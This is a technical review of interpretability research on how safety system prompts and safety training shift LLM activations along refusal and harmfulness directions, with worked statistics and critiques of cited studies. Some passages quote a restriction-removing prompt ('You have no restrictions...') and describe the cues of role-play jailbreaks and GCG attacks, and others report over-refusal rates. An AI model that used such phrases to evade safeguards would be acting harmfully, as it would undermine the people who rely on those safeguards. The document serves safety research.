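Zheng and colleagues measured only the last token of the whole input, which may be the wrong place to look for recognition of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can lead a model to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement that the instructions are harmless.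 *HARC* (2026), which works mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, takes the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from a template token after it. A study could measure recognition of harm and readiness to refuse separately by projecting the shift caused by the safety prompt onto each direction at its own token.

Zheng and colleagues offer an indirect hint about cause. They replaced the words of the safety prompt with trainable vectors and optimised these to move activations for harmful questions along the refusal direction and those for harmless questions against it. A second part of the objective, the harmfulness part, kept the two kinds of question distinguishable. On a separate set of harmful instructions, average compliance fell from 9.8 percent with the original Llama 2 prompt to 1.6 percent with the optimised one. It was 7.8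 percent when the refusal part of the objective was removed and 1.8 percent when the harmfulness part was removed. Training a prompt to move activations toward refusal therefore reduced compliance much more than training it to preserve recognition of harmfulness. But because the target was a top-layer direction fitted to refusal rates, this shows little about how an ordinary safety prompt comes to move activations along that direction.

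### A measure on which safety prompts do very little

A larger study appears to contradict the idea that safety prompts substantially change a model's internals. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 17 chat models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters under 20 system prompts, four in each of five categories. In the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, safety prompts altered an average of 7.3 percent of layers, while personas, such as a Shakespearean actor or a grumpy old man, altered 50.3 percent. Minimal prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" altered 4.9 percent, which was not significantly different from the figure for safety prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, safety prompts altered 9.1 percent of layers and personas altered 81.5 percent.

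Yet a probe could identify a prompt's category from the activations at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8 percent, compared with 21 percent by chance. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode a safety prompt at every layer but do not restructure their computation in response. They see this as one reason users can so often get around safety prompts.

Their layer counts use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the arrangement of two sets of points. Put the activations for the tokens of one query in a matrix X, with one row per token, and the activations for the same tokens under a system prompt in a matrix Y. From every column, subtract that column's mean. Then

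CKA = |YᵀX|² / (|XᵀX| × |YᵀY|)

Here Yᵀ is Y with its rows and columns swapped, and |M| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA is 1 when the tokens keep their arrangement relative to one another, even if the whole arrangement has rotated or changed in scale. It is 0 when the two arrangements are completely dissimilar.

Usama and Chang averaged CKA over 100 queries and counted a layer as altered if the result was below 0.95. Comparisons under identical prompts averaged 0.997, with a spread of 0.003, so a layer at 0.97 has very probably changed, but this threshold counts it as unaltered.

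### How a refusal shift can escape CKA

CKA subtracts each column's mean before comparing activations, which removes any shift that all tokens share. If a safety prompt only adds the same vector to every token's activation, CKA is therefore exactly 1, however long the vector is.

Suppose each activation had only one entry, its projection on the refusal direction. CKA would then be the square of the ordinary correlation. Take a query of three tokens with projections 1, 2 and 3, and compare four possible prompts:

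| Effect of the prompt | New projections | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Raises every token by 5 | 6, 7, 8 | 1 |
| Raises the middle token by 0.2 | 1, 2.2, 3 | 0.987 |
| Raises the middle token by 0.4 | 1, 2.4, 3 | 0.949 |
| Lowers the middle token by 0.4 | 1, 1.6, 3 | 0.949 |

The largest push toward refusal has no effect on CKA. Doubling the shift of the middle token roughly quadruples the difference between CKA and 1, and reversing the shift leaves that difference unchanged.

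Usama and Chang prove that the quadrupling holds generally for small changes. If Y = X + E, where E is the change due to the prompt, the terms proportional to E appear in both the numerator and denominator of the fraction and cancel, leaving a leading term that depends on the square of E. This makes CKA robust to small disturbances, which they consider an advantage, but it is a drawback for studying refusal because the relevant shift may be small compared with the rest of the activation and may occur mainly at the last few tokens.

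Work on other prompts suggests that the shifts CKA can miss are often important. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave three language models the same texts under different task prompts, such as asking for a text's topic or its emotion, and did the same with images in three vision-language models. They then looked for a transformation from the last-token activations under one prompt to those under another. Adding the same fixed vector to every activation accounted for the largest share of the change. This doesn't alter the distances between activations, so a distance-based measure would not detect it. When they added the vector at a single layer while the model was running, its answers moved substantially toward the other task.

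Their result doesn't transfer directly to Usama and Chang's measurements. The fixed vector was common to the last tokens of different inputs, while Usama and Chang's centering removes what the tokens of one query have in common. None of the study's prompts concerned safety, either. But the study shows that a change can leave this kind of geometry untouched and still strongly affect behaviour.

Usama and Chang's 100 queries also limit their result. The queries covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and instruction following, so a safety prompt was unlikely to change the models' behaviour much. A prompt that moved only harmful requests toward refusal would have appeared to do almost nothing. They also used activation patching to test whether the altered layers affect behaviour, but they ran this test on ten coding queries and measured the share of output lines that looked like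 code. This is evidence about formatting and has no clear bearing on refusal.

The probe's success fits with the idea that safety prompts shift the activations consistently. The probe classified the change that a system prompt made to the activations, and a linear classifier can sort such changes only if they point in reliably different directions. But each category had only three or four prompts, so the probe may have learned to identify those particular prompts rather than anything safety prompts have in common.

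Usama and Chang suggest that a safety prompt could work by changing a single direction near the output. Their findings are compatible with the movement that Zheng and colleagues saw. The CKA results do not support the further claim that models fail to act on safety prompts, because one would expect a low CKA score from a simple and effective push toward refusal.

### Restrictive and permissive prompts

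One of the four prompts in the safety category removes restrictions: "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." Usama and Chang compared its effect with that of the three restrictive prompts. For each model, they used the average CKA at every layer to build one profile for the restrictive prompts and one for the permissive prompt. The correlation between the two profiles averaged 0.997, from which they concluded that both kinds of instruction use identical pathways.

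The profiles show how much each layer changed, but not in which direction. In the table above, raising and lowering the middle token gave the same CKA. The same holds approximately for any small change, because E and −E have the same square. A restrictive prompt that pushed activations toward refusal and a permissive one that pushed them equally far away from it would therefore have nearly identical profiles. So could two prompts that moved activations in unrelated directions in the same layers. Correlation also ignores overall size, so it would still be perfect if one prompt reduced CKA below 1 by twice as much as the other at every layer.

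The high correlation might not be specific to safety. Any system prompt puts extra tokens before the query, and some layers may be more sensitive to this than others. If the profile for "You are a helpful assistant" correlated just as strongly with the profile for the restrictive prompt, the 0.997 correlation would be weak evidence about how models process safety instructions.

Comparing directions can show whether a prompt moves activations toward or away from refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, took the mean difference between activations under system prompts that asked for a compliant persona and under prompts that asked for the opposite. The cosine between this difference and the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B, while cosines with a random direction were all between −0.05 and 0.05. The compliant prompts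 therefore moved activations slightly away from refusal. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, only about 8 percent of the difference's squared length was along the refusal direction. The same calculation for a restrictive and a permissive prompt would test Usama and Chang's claim much more directly than the layer profiles do.

### Uniform and harm-specific shifts

Even a clear shift toward refusal leaves open which requests it affects. A safety prompt might push every request toward refusal by the same amount, or it might push only the harmful ones. To separate these possibilities, researchers can subtract the shift on harmless requests, as Nakamura did for training. With p as the average projection on the refusal direction, this difference-in-differences is

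harm-specific shift = [p(harmful, prompt) − p(harmful, no prompt)] − [p(harmless, prompt) − p(harmless, no prompt)]

In the earlier example, the average projection was 2.2 for harmless requests and 7.2 for harmful ones. If a prompt raises both averages by 2, the harm-specific shift is 0 and the gap between the groups remains 5. If it raises the harmless average by 0.5 and the harmful average by 2, the harm-specific shift is 1.5 and the gap grows to 6.5. The uniform part is the shift on harmless requests, here 0.5, and it is likely to cause over-refusal.

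In Zheng and colleagues' plots, the safety prompt seems to move harmless questions somewhat toward refusal, and harmful questions more clearly. The difference-in-differences would measure the gap between these two shifts. Computing it along the harmfulness direction as well would test the recognition explanation without judging by eye whether two clouds of points are further apart.

The calculation has to use projections rather than refusal rates, because the same shift in projection can change refusal rates by different amounts. For example, if a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 20 percent of harmless ones, a uniform shift can raise these rates to about 96 and 37 percent, so the shift would seem to act mainly on harmless requests.

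Signal detection theory deals with this by converting each rate into a position on a normal curve, written z, and combining the positions into two quantities:

discriminability: d′ = z(harmful) − z(harmless)

criterion: c = −½ [z(harmful) + z(harmless)]

Raising z by 0.5 for all requests lowers c by 0.5, which means the model is more ready to refuse, and leaves d′ unchanged. Raising z by 0.5 for harmful requests alone raises d′ by 0.5 and lowers c by 0.25.

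*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* reports c and d′ for 13 models. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that told models to prioritise refusing unsafe requests and 0.55 with prompts that prioritised answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in every model. Replacing vague instructions with explicit ones that included a fallback, such as refusing by default when unsure, lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but hardly changed d′ (2.36 and 2.41). This fits a mostly uniform shift and the readiness explanation.

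The models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the researchers tested these three on only 28 to 30 requests each. The paper cautions that d′ describes refusal behaviour and does not directly measure whether a model recognises harm. These results also cannot show whether the prompts moved the activations or changed the readout.

*EmoRSS* (2026) found that phrasing requests emotionally moved benign ones toward refusal inside the model but changed harmful ones little, so the harm-specific shift was negative. One possible reason is that the harmful requests were already near the maximum refusal signal. A safety prompt could produce the same pattern in a strongly trained model, so a small or negative harm-specific shift there would not prove that the prompt is insensitive to harm.

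No published study appears to have measured how far a general safety prompt shifts a current model's activations along its refusal direction, comparing harmful and harmless requests. *Risk and Refusal* comes closest. It found that adding guidance from clinicians to the prompt lowered the projection on this direction by about 2 to 4 standard deviations in Phi-4-mini and by 0.9 to 2.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. Prompt instructions can therefore shift activations a long way along the refusal direction, but this guidance shifted them away from refusal, and a prompt meant to increase refusal need not work the same way.

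## What safety training changes in the activations

Safety training changes the weights, so it can make a model refuse in more ways than a safety prompt can. It could move harmful requests further along the model's existing refusal direction. It could create a new refusal direction or rotate the old one. It could also change the readout, so that later layers turn the same projection into a refusal more often.

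If safety training moves the activations for requests along the same direction as the safety prompt does, both safeguards change the same internal state. If training creates a new direction, the prompt may still work through the old one. If training strengthens the readout, its effect and the prompt's effect multiply.

### Measurements that separate the possibilities

Suppose we have a refusal direction from the model before training (the old direction) and another from after training (the new direction). The cosine between them shows whether the direction has rotated. Projecting the activations for harmful requests onto the old direction before and after training shows whether they have moved along it.

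Measuring the readout requires an intervention, such as adding the same amount of the old direction to both models and comparing how much the log-odds of refusal rise. If adding 2 units raises the log-odds by 2 before training and by 4 afterwards, the strength k of a linear readout has doubled.

| What training did | Cosine of old and new directions | Projection of harmful requests on the old direction | Effect of an equal push along the old direction |
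|---|---|---|---|
| Moved requests along the old direction | Near 1 | Rises | Same before and after |
| Created or rotated a direction | Low | Need not rise | May shrink |
| Strengthened the readout | Near 1 | Unchanged | Larger after training |

Whether training seems to have moved the activations or changed how later layers use them can depend on the layer measured. Suppose training changes the MLP at layer 15 so that it adds more of the refusal direction whenever an activation contains signs of harm. Activations at layer 10 are unchanged but now lead to more refusal, so the later layers seem to use them differently. At layer 20, the activations for harmful requests have moved along the refusal direction. Both descriptions are correct, so a comparison of safety prompts and safety training has to use the same layer for both.

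The direction computed before safety training can also be misleading, because in a model that rarely refuses, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts probably reflects recognition of harm more than the decision to refuse. Its cosine similarity with the direction computed after training could then be low because the method found harm recognition in one model and refusal in the other, even if training didn't rotate either direction.

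### Refusal in base models

Training can move requests along an existing refusal direction only if the model already has one. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024) looked for this direction in three base models, which have been through pretraining but not chat training. Given 100 harmful instructions, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48 percent on average, compared with 90 percent for their chat versions. Adding a refusal direction from either the base or the chat model raised the base models' refusal rate above 88 percent. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating either direction almost eliminated refusal. The later layers of these two base models therefore already turned the chat model's direction into refusals, and chat training seems to have reinforced that mechanism.

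Unlike in Qwen and Gemma, ablation hardly changed the refusal rate in LLaMA 1. In Vicuna, its chat version, ablation worked with a direction from Vicuna's own activations but not with one from LLaMA 1, which suggests that training added or rotated a direction. LLaMA 1 possibly differs because its data came almost entirely from before the release of ChatGPT, while Qwen and Gemma were pretrained after it and may have learned from ChatGPT's refusals. Another possible reason is that LLaMA 1 is a weaker model, and the three models in the post are too few to separate these explanations.

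The researchers removed Vicuna's usual system prompt when they tested LLaMA 1, so that the base model would not pick up the chat model's behaviour from context. This suited their question, but the post has no results for a model given a safety prompt without safety training.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared refusal directions in base and post-trained models from four families (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma) and found that the direction changed with post-training. A direction from the post-trained model worked in the base model, but one from the base model had only limited effect in the post-trained model. The direction that separates true from false statements stayed very similar and worked in both models, so it is less likely that the refusal directions differed merely because the activations came from two different models.

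One possible explanation for both studies' results is that the base model's later layers already respond to the direction that the post-trained model uses, but harmful requests project only weakly onto it. Subtracting means in the base model would then mostly capture other differences between harmful and harmless requests and miss this direction. Training could have moved requests along this existing direction. Projecting the base model's activations onto the post-trained model's direction would test this explanation.

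Some base models now get safety training during pretraining, so the difference between the base and chat versions would miss part of their safety training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) built regular reflection on safety into pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, attacks on a jailbreak benchmark succeeded 9.89 percent of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.92 and 1.01 percent of the time against two versions pretrained with the reflections.

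### Movement along the refusal direction

Shayegani and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of movement. They fine-tuned two vision-language models to refuse harmful image-marking requests, using training sets of roughly 3,000 to 4,000 examples, of which only 120 to 300 were refusals. They averaged the projection over the upper layers, on a scale where 0 is the harmless mean and 1 is the harmful mean. The table gives their results for the models that learned to refuse in plain text and adds the harm-specific shift.

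| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Benign, before | Benign, after | Harm-specific shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionReasoner-7B | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Most of the movement was specific to harmful requests. Benign requests stayed near the harmless mean but moved slightly toward refusal, by 0.07 and 0.10. Over-refusal on MOSSBench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look risky, rose from 2.3 to 13.0 percent in VisionReasoner and from 15.3 to 24.7 percent in Qwen. A small general shift toward refusal would fit that rise.

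Whether the requests moved along the original refusal direction is less certain. The paper refers to each model's refusal direction, and it fitted its maps of the activations separately for each version of a model. If it also recomputed the refusal direction after fine-tuning, the projection could have risen because the direction rotated. Measuring both versions against the original direction would rule this out.

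Prompting had a far smaller effect on refusal than fine-tuning. With either of two safety prompts, both models refused less than 21 percent of marking requests, averaged over three kinds of harm. Fine-tuning raised the average refusal rate by 76 to 90 percentage points.

The same prompts often worked well when the request was a question the model could answer in text. On a robot-safety benchmark, a general safety prompt raised Qwen's refusal rate from 45.7 to 97.0 percent on harmful questions, but only from 4.9 to 8.5 percent on the matching marking requests. These increases are roughly 3.6 and 0.6 in log-odds, a gap that the lower starting point can't explain if the readout is linear and the prompt pushes both forms equally. Either the prompt moved the activations less for marking requests, or the later layers responded less to the movement when the output had to be coordinates.

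Projections measured under the safety prompt would help decide between these explanations, but Shayegani and colleagues report none. They also did not test a fine-tuned model with a safety prompt.

VisionReasoner's written reasoning suggests that recognising harm was only weakly linked to refusing before fine-tuning. On requests that called for a social stereotype, the model's reasoning supported refusal 64.5 percent of the time, but its final answer was a refusal only 0.6 percent of the time. After fine-tuning with refusals that kept the model's output format, these figures rose to 94.6 and 83.8 percent. On these requests, training seems to have made the model act more often on a judgement it could often already make. On the other two kinds of harm, the original model's reasoning seldom supported refusal.

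### More than one direction in the training shift

Projecting activations onto one direction measures only the change along that direction. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the directions that best describe how training shifted the activations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse difficult jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, and included harmless requests to limit over-refusal. The average harmfulness of its responses to these jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

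At each layer, they recorded the activation x before fine-tuning and the activation on the same input afterwards. They then found the matrix W and the constant vector b that best predict the second from the first:

activation after training ≈ Wx + b

training shift ≈ (W − I)x + b

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x as it is. If training had changed nothing, W would equal I and b would be zero. Pan and colleagues then applied singular value decomposition to W − I, which breaks it into a ranked series of simple parts:

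(W − I)x = s₁(v₁ · x)w₁ + s₂(v₂ · x)w₂ + …

Each part projects x onto an input direction v, multiplies the projection by a strength s, and moves the activation by the result along an output direction w. The part with the largest s gives the dominant component.

In the later layers, the dominant component was a good predictor of whether the model would refuse. Ablating the layer 25 component eliminated the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse. Around layer 14, the dominant component responded mainly to harmful subject matter, such as "divisive ideologies" in one example.

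Smaller components responded to features of particular jailbreaks. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and counteracted the dominant component in layer 25. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, and reinforced the dominant component. A third responded when an imaginary scenario came with an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, I'm happy to help". Ablating this third component removed the learned refusal of one family of jailbreaks that use this pattern, but the model still refused the other kinds. Training had therefore taught the model some cues for specific attacks as well as a general response to harm.

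The number of components needed to describe the shift also varied by layer and method. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, one component was enough in each of the first ten layers. The number peaked around layer 20 and fell back to one at the last layer. After direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the number kept rising through the last layer.

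All the components had a cosine near zero with an ordinary refusal direction. This is limited evidence that training uses new directions, because the paper defines the components as the input directions v. These determine how far each activation moves, but the activation can move in a different direction from v.

Suppose activations have two entries and training adds twice the first entry to the second. An activation of (1, 0) becomes (1, 2), and (3, 1) becomes (3, 7). The input direction is (1, 0) and the output direction is (0, 1). If the refusal direction is also (0, 1), its cosine with the input direction is 0, even though training moves every activation along the refusal direction. If training instead shifted the activations for every request by the same amount, that shift would appear in b and not among the components. Comparing the refusal direction with both b and the output directions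 w would show whether training moved activations along the refusal direction.

Pan and colleagues also started from a model that had already had safety training. The components they found reflect what further training on jailbreaks added, and they note that features the model already had, such as recognising toxic content, may be missing from these components. The earlier training that turns a base model into a chat model could change the activations quite differently.

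### Training methods and the refusal circuit

The refusal direction in a model's activations also depends on how developers train the model to refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), SFT with written reasoning about whether each request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from preferred and rejected answers. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning.

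The study then used activation patching to find the refusal circuit, the components that most affect refusal. In Llama, the largest effect after SFT came from an attention head in layer 30 that reduced refusal. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effects were spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread the effects fairly evenly over the tested components. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects after all three methods.

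The findings about these circuits are less certain than the differences between directions. When the researchers resampled their prompts, the ranking of components in Gemma was unstable, with correlations of only 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO. Between two runs of the same ORPO model, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. ORPO also needed pairs of answers, so its training data differed somewhat from that of the other methods. Even so, the results make it risky to generalise from one trained model, because a safety prompt could share a direction with SFT but share much less with training that includes reasoning.

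### Later tuning and the drift of the refusal direction

Refusal directions can also move when developers train a model for something other than safety. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models on reasoning problems and general dialogue for ten epochs (passes through the data). As they recomputed the refusal direction during training, its cosine similarity with the original fell steadily in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. The deep layers drifted strongly in every model, though in Qwen2 the middle layers drifted most.

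To test whether this drift weakens refusal, they added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × change in projections on the original refusal direction

A penalty weight α of 0.1 or 0.2 usually reduced both the drift and the loss of safety without hurting performance on the new tasks. Weights of 1 or 2 protected safety more but made the model learn less. The result supports a causal role for the refusal direction, but not specifically for its rotation, because the penalty also keeps activations from losing their projection on the old direction. That could preserve refusal by itself.

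Chhabra and colleagues found that a model's refusal direction can keep working after further fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on medical data, which can change the layer where the usual method finds the refusal direction. They then built the earlier model's direction into the weights of the layer that the method chose for the tuned model. The success rate of GCG, an attack that adds optimised text to a request, fell from 31 to 4 percent. The later layers evidently still responded to the earlier direction, so a change in the refusal direction doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the original one.

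### Safety without a subspace of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether five Llama and Qwen models have a subspace, meaning a set of directions and all their combinations, that handles safety separately from general ability. They argue against this idea, which is a more ambitious version of the claim that safety has its own direction. They identified the main directions in which alignment training had changed the weights, then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers. Restricting the new weight changes to those main directions made both kinds of training more effective than restricting them to random directions did. The main directions therefore seem to strongly influence behaviour in general.

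For activations, they compared mathematics prompts with two sets of harmful prompts. They found the directions that account for most of the size of each set's activations and measured the overlap between the resulting subspaces:

overlap = |QᵀR|² / (smaller number of directions)

The columns of Q and R are the main directions for the two sets. The overlap is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are at right angles. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that safe and harmful behaviour are not linearly separable.

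This conclusion doesn't rule out a refusal direction, because the overlap doesn't test for one. The overlap compares the directions the activations occupy, not their positions along those directions. For example, if the activations for harmless requests lay between 2 and 3 on a line and those for harmful requests lay between 7 and 8 on the same line, the two sets would span the same subspace and have an overlap of 1, but a threshold of 5 would separate them perfectly. The overlap could also miss a refusal direction that accounts for too little of the activations' size to be among the main directions.

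The results are better evidence that safety training draws on directions the model also uses for other things. The shift caused by a safety prompt and the shift caused by training might therefore overlap only because both use influential directions. Even if they overlap more than random directions do, that would not be enough to show that they share a mechanism specific to refusal.

### Changed readout

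The clearest case of a changed readout involves reasoning rather than refusal. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of it fine-tuned to reason at length.

They collected 300 reasoning traces from the tuned model and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They then ran both models on the same text, so differences in what the models wrote could not affect the comparison. For each model, they computed a direction by subtracting the overall average activation from the average shortly before backtracking. At layer 10, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

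Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model made it backtrack more, about as much as adding the tuned model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already had a similar direction, and fine-tuning seems to have connected it to backtracking. The base model's direction did not directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so its effect must have depended on later computation.

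Ward and colleagues studied only one tuned model, and the direction explains only part of its backtracking. The direction was present in many places where the model did not backtrack and absent in some where it did. They measured the effect of adding it by counting "wait" and "hmm", a rough measure of backtracking.

The evidence that training changed the readout is much weaker for refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* added refusal directions to Gemma at the layers where they were largest. At the same nominal strength, this lowered attack success by 18.8 percentage points after training with reasoning and by 8 points after SFT. The readout may have been stronger after training with reasoning, but each model received its own direction at its own layers, and the comparison uses rates rather than log-odds.

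*Base LLMs Refuse Too* made the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 refuse by adding a refusal direction to their activations. Safety training therefore can't have built the whole readout, the mechanism that turns this direction into a refusal, in those models. Training may still have strengthened the readout. The paper adjusted the strength of each addition to get an effect, so its results don't show whether additions of equal strength produce more refusal after training.

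## Comparing the two shifts: one direction, several, or a shared part

A prompt shift and a training shift are both vectors, so researchers can calculate how similar their directions are. No published study appears to have done this for a safety prompt and safety training in one model. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare refusals made for different reasons, and from studies that compare prompting with training for traits other than refusal.

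### Cosine similarity and the shared part

With P as the prompt shift and T as the training shift, their cosine similarity is

cosine = (P · T) / (|P| × |T|)

It is 1 when the shifts point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The same quantities split P into a part along T and a residual at right angles to T:

part along T = [(P · T) / (T · T)] × T

residual = P − part along T

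If P = (3, 4) and T = (2, 0), the cosine is 6 / (5 × 2) = 0.6. The part of P along T is (3, 0) and the residual is (0, 4). P has a squared length of 25, and the part along T accounts for 9 of that, or 36 percent. This share always equals the square of the cosine, so a cosine of 0.6 leaves 64 percent of each shift's squared length unexplained by the other.

Other definitions of "shared" give larger figures. Suppose the two shifts have equal lengths, and each is the sum of a common vector and a part of its own, with all three vectors orthogonal. If their cosine is 0.6, the common vector makes up 60 percent of each shift's squared length. If the shared part is instead each shift's projection onto their bisector, the direction halfway between them, it makes up 80 percent.

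| Cosine | Part of one shift along the other | Common vector plus unrelated parts | Part of each shift along the bisector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 75% | 88% |

The bisector gives 50 percent even for unrelated shifts, because both of them contribute to it.

A high cosine can also have nothing to do with refusal. Suppose the first entry of an activation is its projection on the refusal direction and the second reflects a formal tone. A prompt shift of (0, 3) and a training shift of (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.95, but only training moves activations toward refusal. With u as the refusal direction, researchers can check for this by splitting the product:

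P · T = (u · P)(u · T) + product of the parts at right angles to u

Here the refusal direction contributes 0 × 1 = 0 and the formal tone contributes all 9. In the earlier example with u = (0.6, 0.8), the prompt shift (1.2, 1.6) and the training shift (0, 2.5) have a cosine of 0.8, which comes entirely from the refusal direction.

The cosine ignores the size of the two shifts, which may differ a lot. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) used both prompting and fine-tuning to turn language models into six kinds of specialist. Fine-tuning moved the specialists' activations 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than prompting did, as measured by CKA. The shift from a safety prompt could therefore have exactly the same direction as the shift from safety training and still add little to it.

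### Baselines for the cosine

Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore more than six standard deviations above chance. But only 1 percent of one shift's squared length then lies along the other.

Random directions are too easy a baseline to beat, because real shifts don't spread evenly over all the available dimensions. If shifts varied equally in only ten directions, the cosine between two unrelated shifts would have a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a cosine of 0.6 would be less than two standard deviations from zero.

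In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) show how much real training shifts differ from random ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base separately on 24 traits, such as self-preservation or care for humans, and measured each average shift on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, between 0.09 and 0.84, even when the two traits were behavioural opposites. About half of each shift's length lay along a single drift direction shared by all the runs. After they removed this drift, the shifts for traits they expected to be opposite were no more opposed than those for random pairs.

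A safety prompt's shift might therefore have a positive cosine with the shift from almost any fine-tuning. A fairer test would also compare the safety prompt with unrelated training, and safety training with a neutral prompt of similar length. Even an irrelevant prompt can move activations a long way. Among the prompt pairs Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared, those that began with an irrelevant prompt produced the largest changes. If a neutral prompt's shift had a cosine of 0.5 with the safety-training shift and a safety prompt's shift had one of 0.6, most of the apparent agreement would be unrelated to safety.

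The choice of requests also affects the comparison. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), fine-tuning shifted activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts from the fine-tuning domain as on neutral ones. Hunter and colleagues used neutral prompts, which may have made the common drift look more dominant than it would be on relevant prompts. For refusal, it seems best to calculate the cosine separately for harmful and harmless requests.

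Sampling error can also lower the cosine. Researchers can estimate how much by calculating the same shift separately on two halves of the requests. If the two halves of a prompt shift have a cosine of 0.7 with each other and their errors are independent, the shift from all the requests has an expected cosine of at most about 0.91 with a training shift measured without error. If the training shift is equally noisy, that limit drops to about 0.82, and a measured cosine of 0.6 would correspond to a true one of about 0.73.

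### Coordinates in two checkpoints

The prompt shift is a difference between activations within one model, while the training shift is a difference between the activations of two checkpoints (saved sets of weights). Subtracting one checkpoint's activations from another's assumes that a given direction has the same role in both. There is no reason to expect this of models trained separately from scratch, because a network can represent the same information in rotated coordinates if its weights rotate to match. Usama and Chang compared prompts within a single model partly to avoid this problem.

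Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so the coordinates probably stay similar at first, but they may diverge during long training. Researchers could check for this by tracking a direction that safety training is unlikely to change, such as the true-or-false direction that stayed stable in Du, Li and colleagues' comparison. They could also rotate one model's activations to match the other's on neutral inputs, but this might remove part of the change they want to measure.

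### Subspaces and transferred probes

A single average can hide variation between prompts. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) gave three models system prompts with different traits and measured how each trait shifted the activations for harmful requests. Some of the variation in these shifts lay along the direction between harmful and harmless requests. Four directions captured 77 to 79 percent of the variance in each model. The analysis first subtracts the average shift, so it describes how the prompts differ and omits any shift they share.

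If each safeguard produces shifts in several directions, researchers can compare the subspaces that those directions span. They first find the two directions, one from each subspace, with the highest cosine. They then repeat the search among directions at right angles to those already chosen. The angles between the two directions in each pair are the principal angles. When the subspaces have equal dimension, the overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues used is the average squared cosine of these angles.

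Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 10/4,096, or about 0.2 percent. But their best-matching pair of directions has a cosine of around 0.1, because the method searches for the closest match. A study that reports only the smallest principal angle should compare the cosine of that angle with 0.1, and preferably with the cosine for subspaces from unrelated prompts and training.

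A researcher could also train a probe to distinguish refused from answered requests in a model with a safety prompt but no safety training, then test it on a safety-trained model without the prompt. High accuracy would suggest that the activations encode refusal similarly in both conditions. A probe trained to distinguish prompted from unprompted inputs would be useless here because it could succeed by detecting the extra text.

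Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the probe's threshold may be wrong even when its direction is right. Suppose a probe trained under one safeguard separates refused from answered requests at a projection of 5, and under the other safeguard the answered requests lie at 6 and the refused ones at 8. The probe labels every request as refused and gets 50 percent accuracy on equal groups, although its direction still separates them perfectly. A safety prompt that shifts every request could easily produce this pattern. Researchers can avoid the problem by using a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as the probability that a refused request has a higher projection than an answered one.

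### Knowledge refusals and safety refusals

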